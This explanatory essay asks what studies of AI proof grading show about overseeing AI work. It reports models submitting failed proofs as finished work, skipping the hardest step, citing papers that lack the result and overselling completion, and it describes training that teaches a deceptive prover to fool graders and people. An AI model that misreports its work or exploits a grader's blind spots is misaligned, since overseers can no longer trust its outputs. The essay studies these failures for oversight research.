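# What grading mathematical proofs can and cannot teach about overseeing AI in open-ended work

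## Why study oversight with mathematical proofs, and what would make the results carry over?

People now give language models work that someone should check before relying on it, such as program code, scientific analyses and memos for decision-makers. AI safety researchers use "oversight" to mean a person or another AI system judging a system's work in order to accept it, correct it or train on it. Oversight can fail unnoticed when a reviewer accepts work that looks right but is false or doesn't do its job. These failures are hard to study because a reviewer who has just been fooled doesn't know there is anything to report.

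Researchers get around this problem by using mathematics. They have a language model write proofs and a person or another model grade them, then check those grades against a more reliable verdict to find the first grader's mistakes. Proof grading here means deciding whether a proof written in ordinary mathematical language is correct, or how many marks it earns.

Few people care about oversight for the sake of proofs, though, so it matters a good deal whether a finding about proofs also holds for a research report or a policy memo. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt complains that current systems oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly have not. He sees this mostly on harder and larger tasks, and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. Benchmarks, however, over-represent tasks that are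 easy to score, according to *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post also cites anecdotal evidence that models seem to do worse when people grade by hand.

### How a proof-grading experiment works

Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) mainly aimed to build a training set in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, but they also checked their automatic grader with unusual care, and their procedure shows how this kind of grading works. They took 300 exercises from university textbooks, 227 of which asked for a proof, and kept them out of training. Each model under test wrote sixteen solutions per exercise. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-luna, then graded every solution. It received the problem, the textbook's solution and the solution being graded, cut into numbered steps, and had to name the first wrong step, if it found one. It reviewed each solution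 eight times, and a solution passed only if no review found a substantive error.

To get a more reliable judgement, Fang and colleagues gave 600 of the graded solutions, 100 from each of six subjects, to mathematicians with doctorates or comparable qualifications. The mathematicians received the same material as the automatic grader, but weren't told which model had written the solution or what the grader's verdict was. The researchers deliberately included many borderline cases, such as solutions that seven reviews passed and one failed, and reweighted the results to match the full set. One mathematician labelled all 600 solutions. A second independently labelled 180 of them, and a third settled the disagreements, the low-confidence cases and the solutions that a colleague had marked as impossible to judge. A solution counted as having fooled the automatic grader if the grader had passed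 it but the mathematicians found a substantive error in it.

Other experiments vary this setup. The first grader may be a person, and the better verdict may come from someone with more time, more expertise or a model answer. Sometimes the question itself is flawed. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), human evaluators noticed that one exercise asked for a proof of a false statement, while AI judges rewarded solutions that claimed to prove it.

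### Why mathematics

To count a grader's mistakes, these experiments need a second verdict that is better than the grader's, and in mathematics one can usually get it. The human judges behind *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs, had to mark each proof correct or incorrect and give reasons, and they flagged fewer than 3% of the proofs as uncertain. That figure somewhat understates the uncertainty, because judges could also decline to grade a proof that they found too convoluted or that lay outside their expertise. Getting a reliable verdict also takes effort. In the study by Fang and colleagues, two mathematicians agreed on whether to accept or reject in 89% of the cases they both graded, which left about one in ten for a third mathematician.

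Four properties of mathematics make such a verdict obtainable:

- Binary truth: a precisely stated claim is either true or false, with nothing between.
- Local flaws: an error typically sits in one step that a reader can point to, and that step by itself invalidates the argument.
- Eventual checkability: given enough time and effort, somebody can establish the error beyond dispute, if need be by formalisation, which means rewriting the statement and its proof in a language such as Lean, where a program checks every step.
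- Expert agreement: competent people who examine the same proof mostly reach the same verdict.

### Counting the mistakes

The basic measure is the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts. Suppose a grader with a false acceptance rate of 20% receives 100 proofs, 30 of them correct, and accepts 95% of the correct ones. On average, it will accept 28.5 correct proofs and 14 wrong ones. About a third of the accepted proofs are then wrong, and that share matters more than the false acceptance rate to anyone who relies on accepted proofs.

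The two figures come apart because the second depends on the supply of proofs as well as on the grader. If *p* is the share of proofs that are correct, *s* the share of correct proofs that the grader accepts and *f* its false acceptance rate, then

$$\text{wrong share of accepted proofs} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+sp}.$$

If the problems get harder and only 5 of 100 proofs are correct, the same grader, with the same error rates, will accept about 19 wrong proofs and 4.75 correct ones. Four in five of the proofs it accepts will then be wrong.

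*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 graded 48 attempted proofs of two hard olympiad problems. All 48 were flawed, and GPT-5 accepted seven. It therefore judged 41 of the 48 correctly, or 85% (the paper prints 87.2%, apparently a slip), even though every proof it accepted was wrong.

Papers don't all use "false acceptance rate" to mean the same thing, so their figures may not be comparable. Fang and colleagues use it for the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, which was 8.7% in their experiment. Their grader accepted about 42% of all solutions and the mathematicians about 48%, so the false acceptance rate as defined above, the share of wrong solutions that were accepted, works out at roughly 7%. The two rates are close only because about half the solutions were correct.

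### The work that people want to oversee

A target domain is the work to which someone wants to apply a finding from mathematics. In code review, for example, the maintainer of a software project decides whether to merge an AI-written change. *benchmarking real work* proposes using this decision to grade tasks that are hard to score automatically. In research, a laboratory's reviewer might have to decide whether the experiments in an AI-written report support its conclusion that a new model behaves honestly. In policy advice, an official might have to decide whether to act on an AI-written memo that recommends a tax on sugary drinks.

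These tasks differ from proof grading in how clearly one can define success. The alignment researcher Jan Leike distinguished between crisp and fuzzy tasks in his 2024 essay *Crisp and fuzzy tasks*. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues), published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, builds on that distinction. It defines a crisp task as one with clear criteria, where one can verify success and experts reliably agree on the right answer. It gives proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment as examples. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an output is good. Deciding what a research paper implies is a fuzzy task. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike thinks that fuzzy tasks such as applying research taste might be the bottleneck in automating alignment research.

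A fuzzy task is not necessarily hard to supervise. People can recognise a picture of a bus even though nobody can write down exactly what makes it one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is also systematically wrong. Their historical example is the luminiferous ether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists supposed light waves to travel through. Physicists widely accepted it despite a lack of supporting evidence, so polling more of them in 1880 would have done little to correct the error. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905.

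The ether also shows that a fuzzy task can have a right answer. Leike makes the same point in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. His examples are judging whether a statement is true and whether an AI agent harmed someone during a long task. He says the answer to such problems is "out there somewhere", though the people training the system usually don't see it.

Mathematics and other kinds of work both involve crisp and fuzzy questions. Running a program's tests is a crisp check, but a maintainer also has to judge whether a change belongs in the project. Bowkis and colleagues point out that apparently crisp research tasks contain many small judgement calls, such as which behaviours to look for or how to present a result. Even the mathematicians who graded proofs for Fang and colleagues had to use their judgement to decide when a proof was "sufficiently justified".

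### What might carry over

Social scientists have studied this kind of inference for decades under the name external validity, the degree to which a finding from one setting holds in another. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, ask more exactly whether a causal relationship holds over variations in persons, settings, treatments and outcomes. For example, if a kindergarten programme raised the reading scores of poor African American children in Memphis in the 1980s, would a partly similar programme raise the mathematics scores of poor Hispanic children in Dallas tomorrow? Dallas is a different case from Memphis rather than a broader one, much as a policy memo is a different case from a proof. Inferring from proofs to memos is riskier, however, because Dallas at least has mathematics tests, whereas there may be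 no trustworthy way to mark the memo.

At least three things might survive such a move, and they do not survive equally well.

A specific number is the least likely kind of result to carry over. The 8.7% that Fang and colleagues report comes from one grader, one set of instructions and one mixture of solutions, and the formula above shows how much changing the mixture alone could shift it. It would be rash to apply that figure to a different set of proofs, let alone to code.

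A ranking of methods is more likely to hold in other settings. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) had three inexpensive models grade the same proofs and compared ways of combining their votes. Requiring all three to pass a proof gave the highest precision (the share of accepted proofs that are correct), and a majority vote gave the highest recall (the share of correct proofs that are accepted). The same pattern appeared on a second benchmark.

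Part of that ordering follows from logic alone. Any proof that passes unanimously also passes by majority, so with the same three graders, a unanimity rule can never accept more correct proofs, or more wrong ones, than a majority rule does. The same is true of memos. But unanimity improves precision only if, among proofs that win a majority, wrong ones fail to get the third vote more often than correct ones do. Graders who share a blind spot will pass the same bad work unanimously, and the stricter rule will then mainly reject good work.

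The third thing that might carry over is the mechanism, the process that produces the effect. To say when an ordering will hold, one has to know the mechanism that made it hold before. Shadish and colleagues count causal explanation among five principles that scientists use to generalise, along with more modest ones such as judging how similar two settings look. *External Validity and Evidence Accumulation* (Slough and Tyson, 2024) goes further and puts causal mechanisms at the centre of the subject. This approach suggests a test for findings about proofs: a lesson should carry over to a target domain if its mechanism doesn't depend on any property that the domain lacks.

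Rejecting a solution if even one of eight reviews is bad makes sense for proofs, because a single false step invalidates a proof. If eight careful reviewers read a twenty-page memo on sugar taxes, at least one will very probably find a substantive fault, such as a dated statistic or an objection the memo ignores. Most faults in a memo don't invalidate the whole memo, so the same rule would reject good memos along with bad ones.

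Bowkis and colleagues argue that if developers train a model to win human approval, its remaining errors will concentrate among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This requires a fallible reviewer, a training method that rewards approval, and work that can contain errors, even if it can't be judged simply true or false. It can happen whether or not the error sits in one step, experts agree about it, or anybody ever finds it. If experiments with proofs confirm the claim, there is good reason to expect the same of memos.

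The test is only as reliable as our knowledge of the mechanism, as an example from Shadish and colleagues shows. In the 1990s Judah Folkman's laboratory in Boston reported that a drug, Endostatin, shrank tumours by limiting their blood supply. Other respected researchers could not reproduce the effect, even with drugs shipped from Folkman's laboratory, until they travelled there and learned how to store and handle the drug and where and at what angle to inject it. The mechanism was real, but it depended on conditions that the original team did not fully understand. The list of four properties of mathematics may likewise be incomplete, so a lesson that passes the test can be presumed to carry over but still needs a trial in the new domain. A lesson that fails the test may still hold there for some other reason, but the experiments with proofs would not be evidence for it.

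## What has proof grading shown about convincing but wrong work?

Experiments with proofs suggest six lessons that might apply elsewhere. Models present failed attempts as finished work. Selecting work by a fallible grader's verdict favours work with errors that the grader misses. Graders are swayed by form, and sometimes by the aids meant to help them. Checking each step finds errors that an overall reading misses. Training can make a model's work easier to check but somewhat less accurate. Finally, when a proof is formalised, persuasive writing can't affect whether its steps are judged valid.

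The evidence for the six is uneven, and much of it comes from 2024 and 2025 models, which were much weaker than current systems and often failed at school olympiad problems.

### What AI systems could prove in 2026

The best evidence on research-level proof comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished work. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first formally graded round. Contributors supplied ten problems, each with a solution of at most eight pages that had never been public. The organisers tried the problems beforehand on several strong models, with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none.

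The organisers then ran four systems themselves, without human help and with a limit of 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were university harnesses, which are programs that call publicly available models. Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written each one. Each solution received one of four ratings: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. An error counted as minor if the referee would trust a competent mathematician to repair it without anyone checking the repair.

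Seven of the ten problems received at least one solution in the top two categories. That count is generous because it includes every problem that at least one of four systems solved. No system made substantial progress on one problem in metric geometry.

A third round followed in October 2026, with ten new problems and five systems. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that both the problems and the scoring changed, so the two rounds should not be read as a trend. A solution graded "correct" in the third round could still contain small errors that are easy to fix.

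The best systems now prove many results that would take a specialist days or weeks. But someone who receives ten proofs from a system that gets nine of them right still has to find the wrong one.

### Failed attempts that look finished

*The Open Proof Corpus* contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote in 2025, mostly for school olympiad problems. The models admitted that they could not solve the problem in only 114 of the more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, or less than 7%. OpenAI's o3 wrote all but five of these admissions, but even o3 was more likely to hand in a wrong proof than to admit failure.

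This doesn't show that the models knew they had failed. When four of them graded proofs from the same collection, three graded their own proofs less accurately than those from any other source, so they may often have missed their own mistakes. The prompt also told the models to write full solutions, and nothing in the set-up rewarded admitting failure.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that referees in First Proof's second round often saw AI solutions work through the routine parts in meticulous detail and then hurry over the hardest step. Some solutions claimed that the key step followed from "standard arguments", and some cited papers that don't contain the result. Whatever the reason for the gap, the reader gets a solution in which most lines are right but the most important step is missing.

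The second round offers little sign that 2026 models admit failure more often. The referees received 39 of a possible 40 solutions from four systems working on ten problems, and a technical fault caused the missing one. The systems submitted solutions even to the problem on which none of them made progress. However, the rules required ten documents from each system, so a system had no easy way to decline.

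In the third round, referees scored solutions from −1 to 1 and counted a declined problem as zero, so a system could now score higher by declining a problem than by submitting a bad proof. Siege, a package of instructions for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems, and three of the five solutions it submitted were correct. Someone relying on Siege's submissions would have had two bad proofs to catch, rather than perhaps seven if it had submitted a solution to every problem.

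The change in scoring may explain some of this. Suppose a correct proof earns 1, a blank page 0 and a wrong proof −1. A system then gains on average by submitting only if its proof is more likely right than wrong. If a wrong proof and a blank page both earn zero, as in most earlier benchmarks, submitting never lowers the score. *From Solvers to Research* notes that the newer design accounts for the burden of reading an incorrect proof. The result, from one system on ten problems, shows that a 2026 model can hold back failed work under suitable instructions, but not that models usually do.

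Convincing but wrong work probably requires only that a finished-looking attempt is rewarded at least as much as admitting failure, and that the model either misses the failure or has no reason to report it.

### Selecting for errors that the grader can't see

People rarely ask a model for one proof and grade it. They often generate several and keep one that passes, a method known as best-of-*n* selection. Every extra wrong attempt is then another chance to fool the grader. If the grader's false acceptance rate is *f* and its mistakes on different attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* wrong attempts passes is

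$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A grader that accepts 20% of wrong proofs has an 83% chance ($1-0.8^8$) of accepting at least one of eight wrong attempts. At the rate of roughly 7% implied by Fang and colleagues' figures, the chance would still be 44%.

Independence is a strong assumption. If all eight attempts contain the same mistake, the grader will probably treat them alike, and if it gives them all the same verdict, the chance stays at 20%. Real attempts at one problem presumably fall between this extreme and full independence.

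Selection also changes which errors are left. Imagine that a model makes two kinds of error. Four in five of its wrong proofs contain a plain error, of which the grader misses 5%. The rest contain a subtle error, of which it misses 80%. The overall false acceptance rate is then

$$0.8\times 0.05+0.2\times 0.8=0.20.$$

Of 100 wrong proofs, 20 pass grading. Subtle errors appear in 16 of those 20, but in a fifth of all 100.

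Training on the grader's verdicts can make matters worse. Suppose the next version of the model imitates the accepted proofs, so that four fifths of its wrong proofs now contain subtle errors. The same grader will accept 65% of them. Nothing about the grader has changed, but its measured error rate from before training is now badly out of date. (The example leaves out the correct proofs, which training also reinforces. A model may well make fewer errors overall while a larger share of them slip through.)

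Experiments confirm that selecting a correct proof depends heavily on how the candidates are graded. In one experiment in *The Open Proof Corpus*, o4-mini wrote eight proofs per problem and chose the best one itself. A single attempt was correct 26% of the time. Standard methods, in which the model judged each proof separately, raised this to 36%, and comparing proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, raised it to 47%. On the problems where humans had graded all eight attempts, having more than about five to choose from didn't improve the results of separate judging, but it did improve those of pairwise comparison.

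Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, found a similar shortfall with sixteen attempts per problem. The proofs picked by a simple yes-or-no grader averaged 2.48 points out of 7, while those picked by their best automatic grader, ProofGrader, averaged 4.14. Selection by human grades would have reached 4.62, so the attempts included better proofs that the simple grader missed.

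Neither experiment isolates the concentration of hidden errors. Even without a blind spot, a yes-or-no grader does badly because it can't tell two accepted proofs apart. The concentration follows from the arithmetic if some errors are harder for the grader to see than others and something rewards passing.

### Graders and what sways them

A wrong proof shouldn't get a higher mark because it includes a claim that many people agree with it. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether such claims raise marks. They had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors to problems from six mathematics benchmarks, ranging from primary-school arithmetic to university level. The solutions were short calculations because the researchers had removed proofs from the set. They then inserted one of seven kinds of persuasion, such as flattery, an appeal to an expert's approval,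 or a claim that the judge had approved similar reasoning before. Fourteen language models scored the solutions from 0 to 5.

All fourteen judges were susceptible. For four of them, the researchers counted how often each technique raised the average score across 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. Mentioning the effort put into the solution worked in 23 of them and appealing to the judge's earlier verdicts in 22, while asking for pity worked in only seven. Larger models weren't much more resistant.

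But the effects were small. The largest reported for those judges was an 8% increase in the scores GPT-3.5-turbo gave on a set of competition problems, from 3.88 to 4.19 out of five. Even without persuasion, that judge gave flawed solutions nearly four points. Some of the solutions deserved partial credit, but leniency seems to have been a bigger problem than flattery. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

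Aids such as a reference solution or a marking scheme should help a grader avoid being fooled by a polished but empty argument. Ma and colleagues tested this on 435 proofs that models wrote for competition problems. Experts graded the proofs from 0 to 7, and six language models graded them with different aids. The table shows how many more points, on average, each model gave than the experts did.

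| Grader | No aids | Marking scheme | Marking scheme and reference solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +0.92 | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5 | +1.03 | −0.18 | +0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +1.50 | +0.15 | +0.63 |
| o4-mini | +1.57 | +0.31 | +0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +2.58 | +0.42 | +0.73 |
| GPT-4o | +2.61 | +1.00 | +1.82 |

All six models were too generous when they graded without aids, and a marking scheme corrected most of this. But adding the correct solution to the marking scheme made them all more generous again, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. This helped o3, which had been too strict with the marking scheme alone, but moved the other five further from the experts' grades on average. Possibly, a grader that has seen a correct proof fills in the steps missing from a wrong one.

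The type of grade also seems to matter. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, eight models decided only whether a proof was correct, and giving them the reference solution barely changed their accuracy. For most of the models, the change was under three percentage points.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe the most striking failures in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, producing 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs with expert grades. Fourteen models graded these proofs with and without a reference solution and marking scheme. These aids improved the grading on average but made it worse for three models that the researchers call smaller.

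Experts gave one of the wrong proofs zero points. Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, graded it sixteen times without the reference solution or marking scheme and gave it 0.85 out of 7 on average. In one typical response, it called the solution "fundamentally flawed" and explained why. When it had both aids, it gave the proof 5.75. The marking scheme included points for showing that a certain graph was connected and planar, and the proof contained passages on both. The model awarded those points, although it had rejected the same claims when grading without the aids.

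The researchers chose this case because its gap was among the largest, so it isn't typical. Across all 48 proofs, the aids increased Qwen3-8B's average error from 2.4 to 3.1 points. Kimi-K2.5 had an even larger gap on another worthless proof, which it scored 0.69 without the aids and a perfect 7 in every attempt with them.

Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to how marking schemes work. Each line of a scheme describes part of the correct proof, and a student who misapplies the right theorem will write something that resembles that line. A weak grader matches the two and awards the point. The researchers say larger models avoid this problem because they check whether an early error undermines what follows.

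One of the paper's cases casts some doubt on that. Using the marking scheme, Google's Gemini 3 Pro penalised a worthless proof for a mistaken definition at the start, then awarded full marks for two later parts that depended on that definition. The proof's average grade was 5.25. The paper gives no grade for this proof without aids, so the marking scheme may not have caused the error. Still, the large model made the same kind of mistake as the small ones.

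Repeated grading doesn't fix overly generous scores. Gemini's sixteen gradings agreed on 38 of the 48 proofs, and the majority vote was about 1.4 points too high on average, the same as a single grading. Voting removes random mistakes, but Gemini made nearly the same mistake each time.

The researchers had more success when they made the model argue against its first impression by defending each possible grade from 0 to 7, then judging which defence fitted the proof best. This reduced Gemini's overgrading to about 0.3 points and raised the share of grades that exactly matched the experts' from 36% to 45%. But part of the gain comes from a rule that picks the lower grade when two defences score equally well. In one of the published cases, this rule alone produced the right grade.

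During the grading of *The Open Proof Corpus*, the organisers began giving the judges an AI-written list of possible problems in each proof, without a verdict. The judges said the lists made them faster and better at finding errors. To check for bias, the organisers compared how often the judges agreed with the AI's own verdicts before and after the change, and found no significant difference. That is reassuring about bias, but the only evidence that the lists improved accuracy is the judges' own impressions.

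### Reading step by step

Someone who reads a proof as a whole can miss an error when most of the proof is right. Someone who checks it step by step only has to decide whether each line follows from the earlier ones. Many automatic graders, including the one Fang and colleagues built, therefore work through numbered steps.

Few studies directly compare the two ways of reading. The best-known related experiment is in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), where Lightman and colleagues trained two graders on model-written solutions to competition problems. One learned from human labels on every step, the other only from whether the final answer was right. Each then picked the best of many solutions to each new problem. The grader trained on step labels picked a solution with the right answer for 78% of the problems, compared with 72% for the other. This supports training graders on steps, but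 it doesn't directly show that a given grader finds more errors in a proof by reading it in pieces.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) comes closer. Its method divides a proof into blocks and checks each one separately. To test it on research mathematics, the researchers used 16 solutions from First Proof's second round, after excluding one system's solutions because they contained so many errors. Only three of the 16 were free of errors. Referees' reports identified 24 errors in the other 13, so graders can be compared by how many of these they find. With so few errors, finding three more raises a grader's detection rate by 12.5 percentage points, so a test of this size can only reveal large differences between methods.

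The failures with marking schemes show that a grader can examine each part of a proof without accounting for how the parts depend on one another. GPT-5 mini graded a proof that used Hall's theorem, a standard result about matching people to things they will accept. It wrote that the part using the theorem relied on a definition it had just found to be wrong, and gave partial credit anyway.

How a grader scores the errors it finds therefore matters as much as how closely it reads. Fang and colleagues failed a proof for even one substantive error, whereas adding up marks for separate parts lets a worthless proof earn points for everything after the error. If the lesson holds, it holds because errors occur in particular steps, a reader can judge a step on its own, and a faulty step counts against whatever depends on it.

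### Training a model to be checkable

The methods so far take the proof as it comes and try to improve the grader. One can also train the model that writes the proofs, so that its work becomes easier to check. In a prover-verifier game, one model (the prover) writes solutions and a weaker one (the verifier) judges them, and each learns from the other. Kirchner and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this on primary-school word problems with known answers. The training ran in rounds:

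1. The verifier, a small model, learns to predict whether a solution is correct. It trains on solutions whose correctness the researchers know from the answers.
2. A helpful prover learns to write correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
3. A deceptive prover, which the paper calls "sneaky", learns to write incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
4. The new solutions, honest and deceptive, join the verifier's training material, and the next round begins.

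The deceptive prover looks for errors the verifier misses. In the example with subtle errors above, the grader stayed the same while the model learned to exploit it. Here the verifier is trained on the errors that fooled it, so the same trick should work less well in the next round. The helpful prover then has to write solutions that can be told apart from increasingly good fakes.

Kirchner and colleagues then asked people to judge solutions under a time limit. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, even though only the small verifier, not people, had judged solutions during training. They also became less accurate at judging the deceptive prover's solutions. The game made honest work clearer, but as a by-product it produced a model that was better at fooling people.

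The researchers also trained a model only to give correct answers. Its solutions became harder for people to check, but it was more accurate than the helpful prover. The accuracy lost by making solutions checkable is now called the legibility tax.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the tax with a version of the game that splits the prover's job between two models, a solver and a translator. The solver is trained only to get the right answer. After that training stops, the translator learns to rewrite the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check, while keeping the answer. The solver no longer has to trade accuracy for clarity, but the reader checks the translator's account of the solution, which may differ from how the solver reached the answer.

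In both versions, the verifier needs reliable labels showing which solutions are right and which are wrong. Without known answers, nobody could determine when the deceptive prover had succeeded or when the verifier had failed.

### Taking persuasion out of the steps

Formalisation removes the grader's judgement from checking the steps. In Lean, every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules, and a small program checks that it does. Flattery and phrases like "by standard arguments" do not affect the result. Submitting a thousand attempts does not help a wrong proof pass either, because the program's false acceptance rate is negligible, barring bugs. The program would have rejected every attempted proof of the false exercise in *QEDBENCH*, if someone had translated the exercise faithfully into Lean.

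For a long time the obstacle was that models were much worse at writing formal proofs than ordinary ones. In 2025, *The Open Proof Corpus* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote correct ordinary proofs for almost 83% of problems from the Putnam, a North American university competition, while the best formal model in the comparison solved less than 19%. A more elaborate private system, Seed-Prover, had reached 50%. Ma and colleagues cited the difficulty of translating ordinary proofs into formal ones as a reason to grade ordinary proofs instead. These success rates are now out of date. Many of the research manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean proofs.

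Lean checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to read that statement and the definitions it uses, and decide whether it matches the original problem. A model could prove an easier theorem that looks like the intended one, and Lean would accept the proof. With Lean, the text that could mislead a reader is a few lines long instead of perhaps twelve pages.

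## Is there a right answer to be wrong about?

An attempted proof either establishes the theorem or it doesn't, so researchers can label each attempt correct or incorrect. Even a persuasive near miss gets the same label as nonsense.

For *QEDBENCH*, experts graded more than 1,300 proofs by five models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.9 or more was a pass. In analysis, the study of limits and continuous functions, models often averaged about 0.88, even though far fewer of their proofs passed than that average might suggest. Many proofs scored 0.75 because they were well organised and mostly sound but had a subtle, fatal gap, such as confusing two kinds of convergence. Someone who needs the theorem can't rely on a proof with such a gap. There is still a reason to use finer grades in training because, as *QEDBENCH* warns, a reward based only on pass or fail ignores what a model got right.

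Graders can make mistakes even when there is a right answer. The AI judges passed between 38.0% (GPT-5.2 Pro) and 74.8% (Llama 4 Maverick) of the proofs that the experts failed, and they were just as lenient when the researchers asked for a plain pass or fail. Because the proofs were either right or wrong, the researchers could count these passes as mistakes rather than differences in taste. Current models may do better.

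An exercise that asks for a proof of a false statement is an especially clear test of a grader. No valid proof can exist, so anyone who knows the statement is false can reject every supposed proof without reading it. Some of the judges in *QEDBENCH* gave invented proofs of false statements 0.9, a passing grade, and marked down solvers that had found a counterexample. These are individual cases, so they don't show how often this happens. The judges may have been rewarding solvers for following the instruction to write a proof.

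Some newer systems guard against this. The grading instructions in *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark for theoretical computer science, include a check for false premises. *Maestro* (2026) describes a system for developing Lean proofs that also accepts a refutation, provided Lean has checked a proof of the exact negation or a faithful counterexample. *MECA* (2026) sorts an AI agent's conjectures into proved, refuted and unresolved. A conjecture can stay unresolved because the proof is too hard, the wording is ambiguous or an assumption is missing. In the last two cases, working harder on the proof won't help until somebody decides what the conjecture should say.

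### Navier–Stokes: one theorem and two proofs

A precise statement is either true or false, but readers usually want to know something less precise. One of the Millennium Prize Problems concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Smithsonian Magazine calls it "a yes or no question" about whether the equations always have smooth solutions or part of a fluid can become infinitely fast. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the problem by finding a case where the speed becomes infinite, and published a written proof and a Lean formalisation. Scientific American reported that the equations were "fatally flawed" and that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees" that the proof is correct.

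The theorem is narrower than the headline finding that the equations are flawed. As The Rundown AI explains, it concerns a fluid that starts at rest and is then pushed by a smooth external force acting in a limited region for a limited time. The official problem can be solved by proving any one of four statements, two of which allow such a force. A proof of either of those two wouldn't settle whether a fluid can do the same without being pushed.

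The written proof raises a separate problem. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared it with the Lean code and found that the two don't match. They first illustrate what can go wrong with a small theorem:

$$x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0\quad\text{for } x\ge -1.$$

The theorem is true, but the proof they wrote for it is wrong because it factorises the left side as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ instead of $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean, it returned a valid proof with the correct factorisation. Lean correctly accepted that proof, but anyone who took this as a check of the written argument would have wrongly concluded that the argument was correct.

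In OpenAI's case, the mismatch is subtler. One lemma takes a smooth function $F$, solves an equation that contains it, and bounds the size of the solution $N^{-1}F$ and its first $m$ derivatives. The paper and the closest Lean result give different bounds:

$$\text{paper: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}},\qquad \text{Lean: } \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The Lean version needs control over one more derivative of $F$, so it is weaker. Since $F$ has derivatives of every order, the extra one may well make no difference to the final theorem, but the Lean code doesn't prove the estimate in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues found a larger mismatch in an estimate involving the fluid's pressure, where both the bound and the proof method differ.

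They blame how success is tested. The AI system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts some proof of the formal theorem, and nothing checks whether that proof still follows the written one. If the written argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by departing from it.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem stands, and the problem is for mathematicians trying to learn the method from the paper. Bastounis and colleagues write that formalisation "may offer no confidence" in a written argument. That seems right as a general warning, but too strong where the written and Lean versions are as close as they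 are in the lemma.

### Yang–Mills: what "exists" means

Mathematicians had agreed in advance which statements would count as an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's next claim, about Yang–Mills theory, was harder to define precisely. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces. In *Report on the Status of the Yang-Mills Millenium Prize Problem*, Douglas (2004) describes the prize problem as proving that, for a broad class of symmetry groups, the quantum version of the theory exists in four-dimensional space-time and has a mass gap, which means that the lightest particle has a mass above zero.

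A claim that a mathematical object exists is true or false only once someone has listed the properties the object must have. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced a rigorous existence proof for several theories, including the theory of the strong nuclear force and what it called a "unified completion of the Standard Model". It said the work included the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, the version without matter particles. Woit (2026), in *Secret Unified Physics Slop*, complained that the announcement didn't say what "existence" meant. A commenter on this blog post pointed out that proving *some* quantum theory exists isn't enough, because it might be a free theory, in which particles never interact, constructed in a complicated way. The commenter knew of no standard list of checks that would rule this out.

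OpenAI gave the material to a committee of five physicists. On 10 November they said they were satisfied that the Lean theorem matched the existence half of the problem, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. They also said they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. The result provides no information about the mass gap.

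In a later statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say that the hard question in checking the proof is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory, so the committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed.

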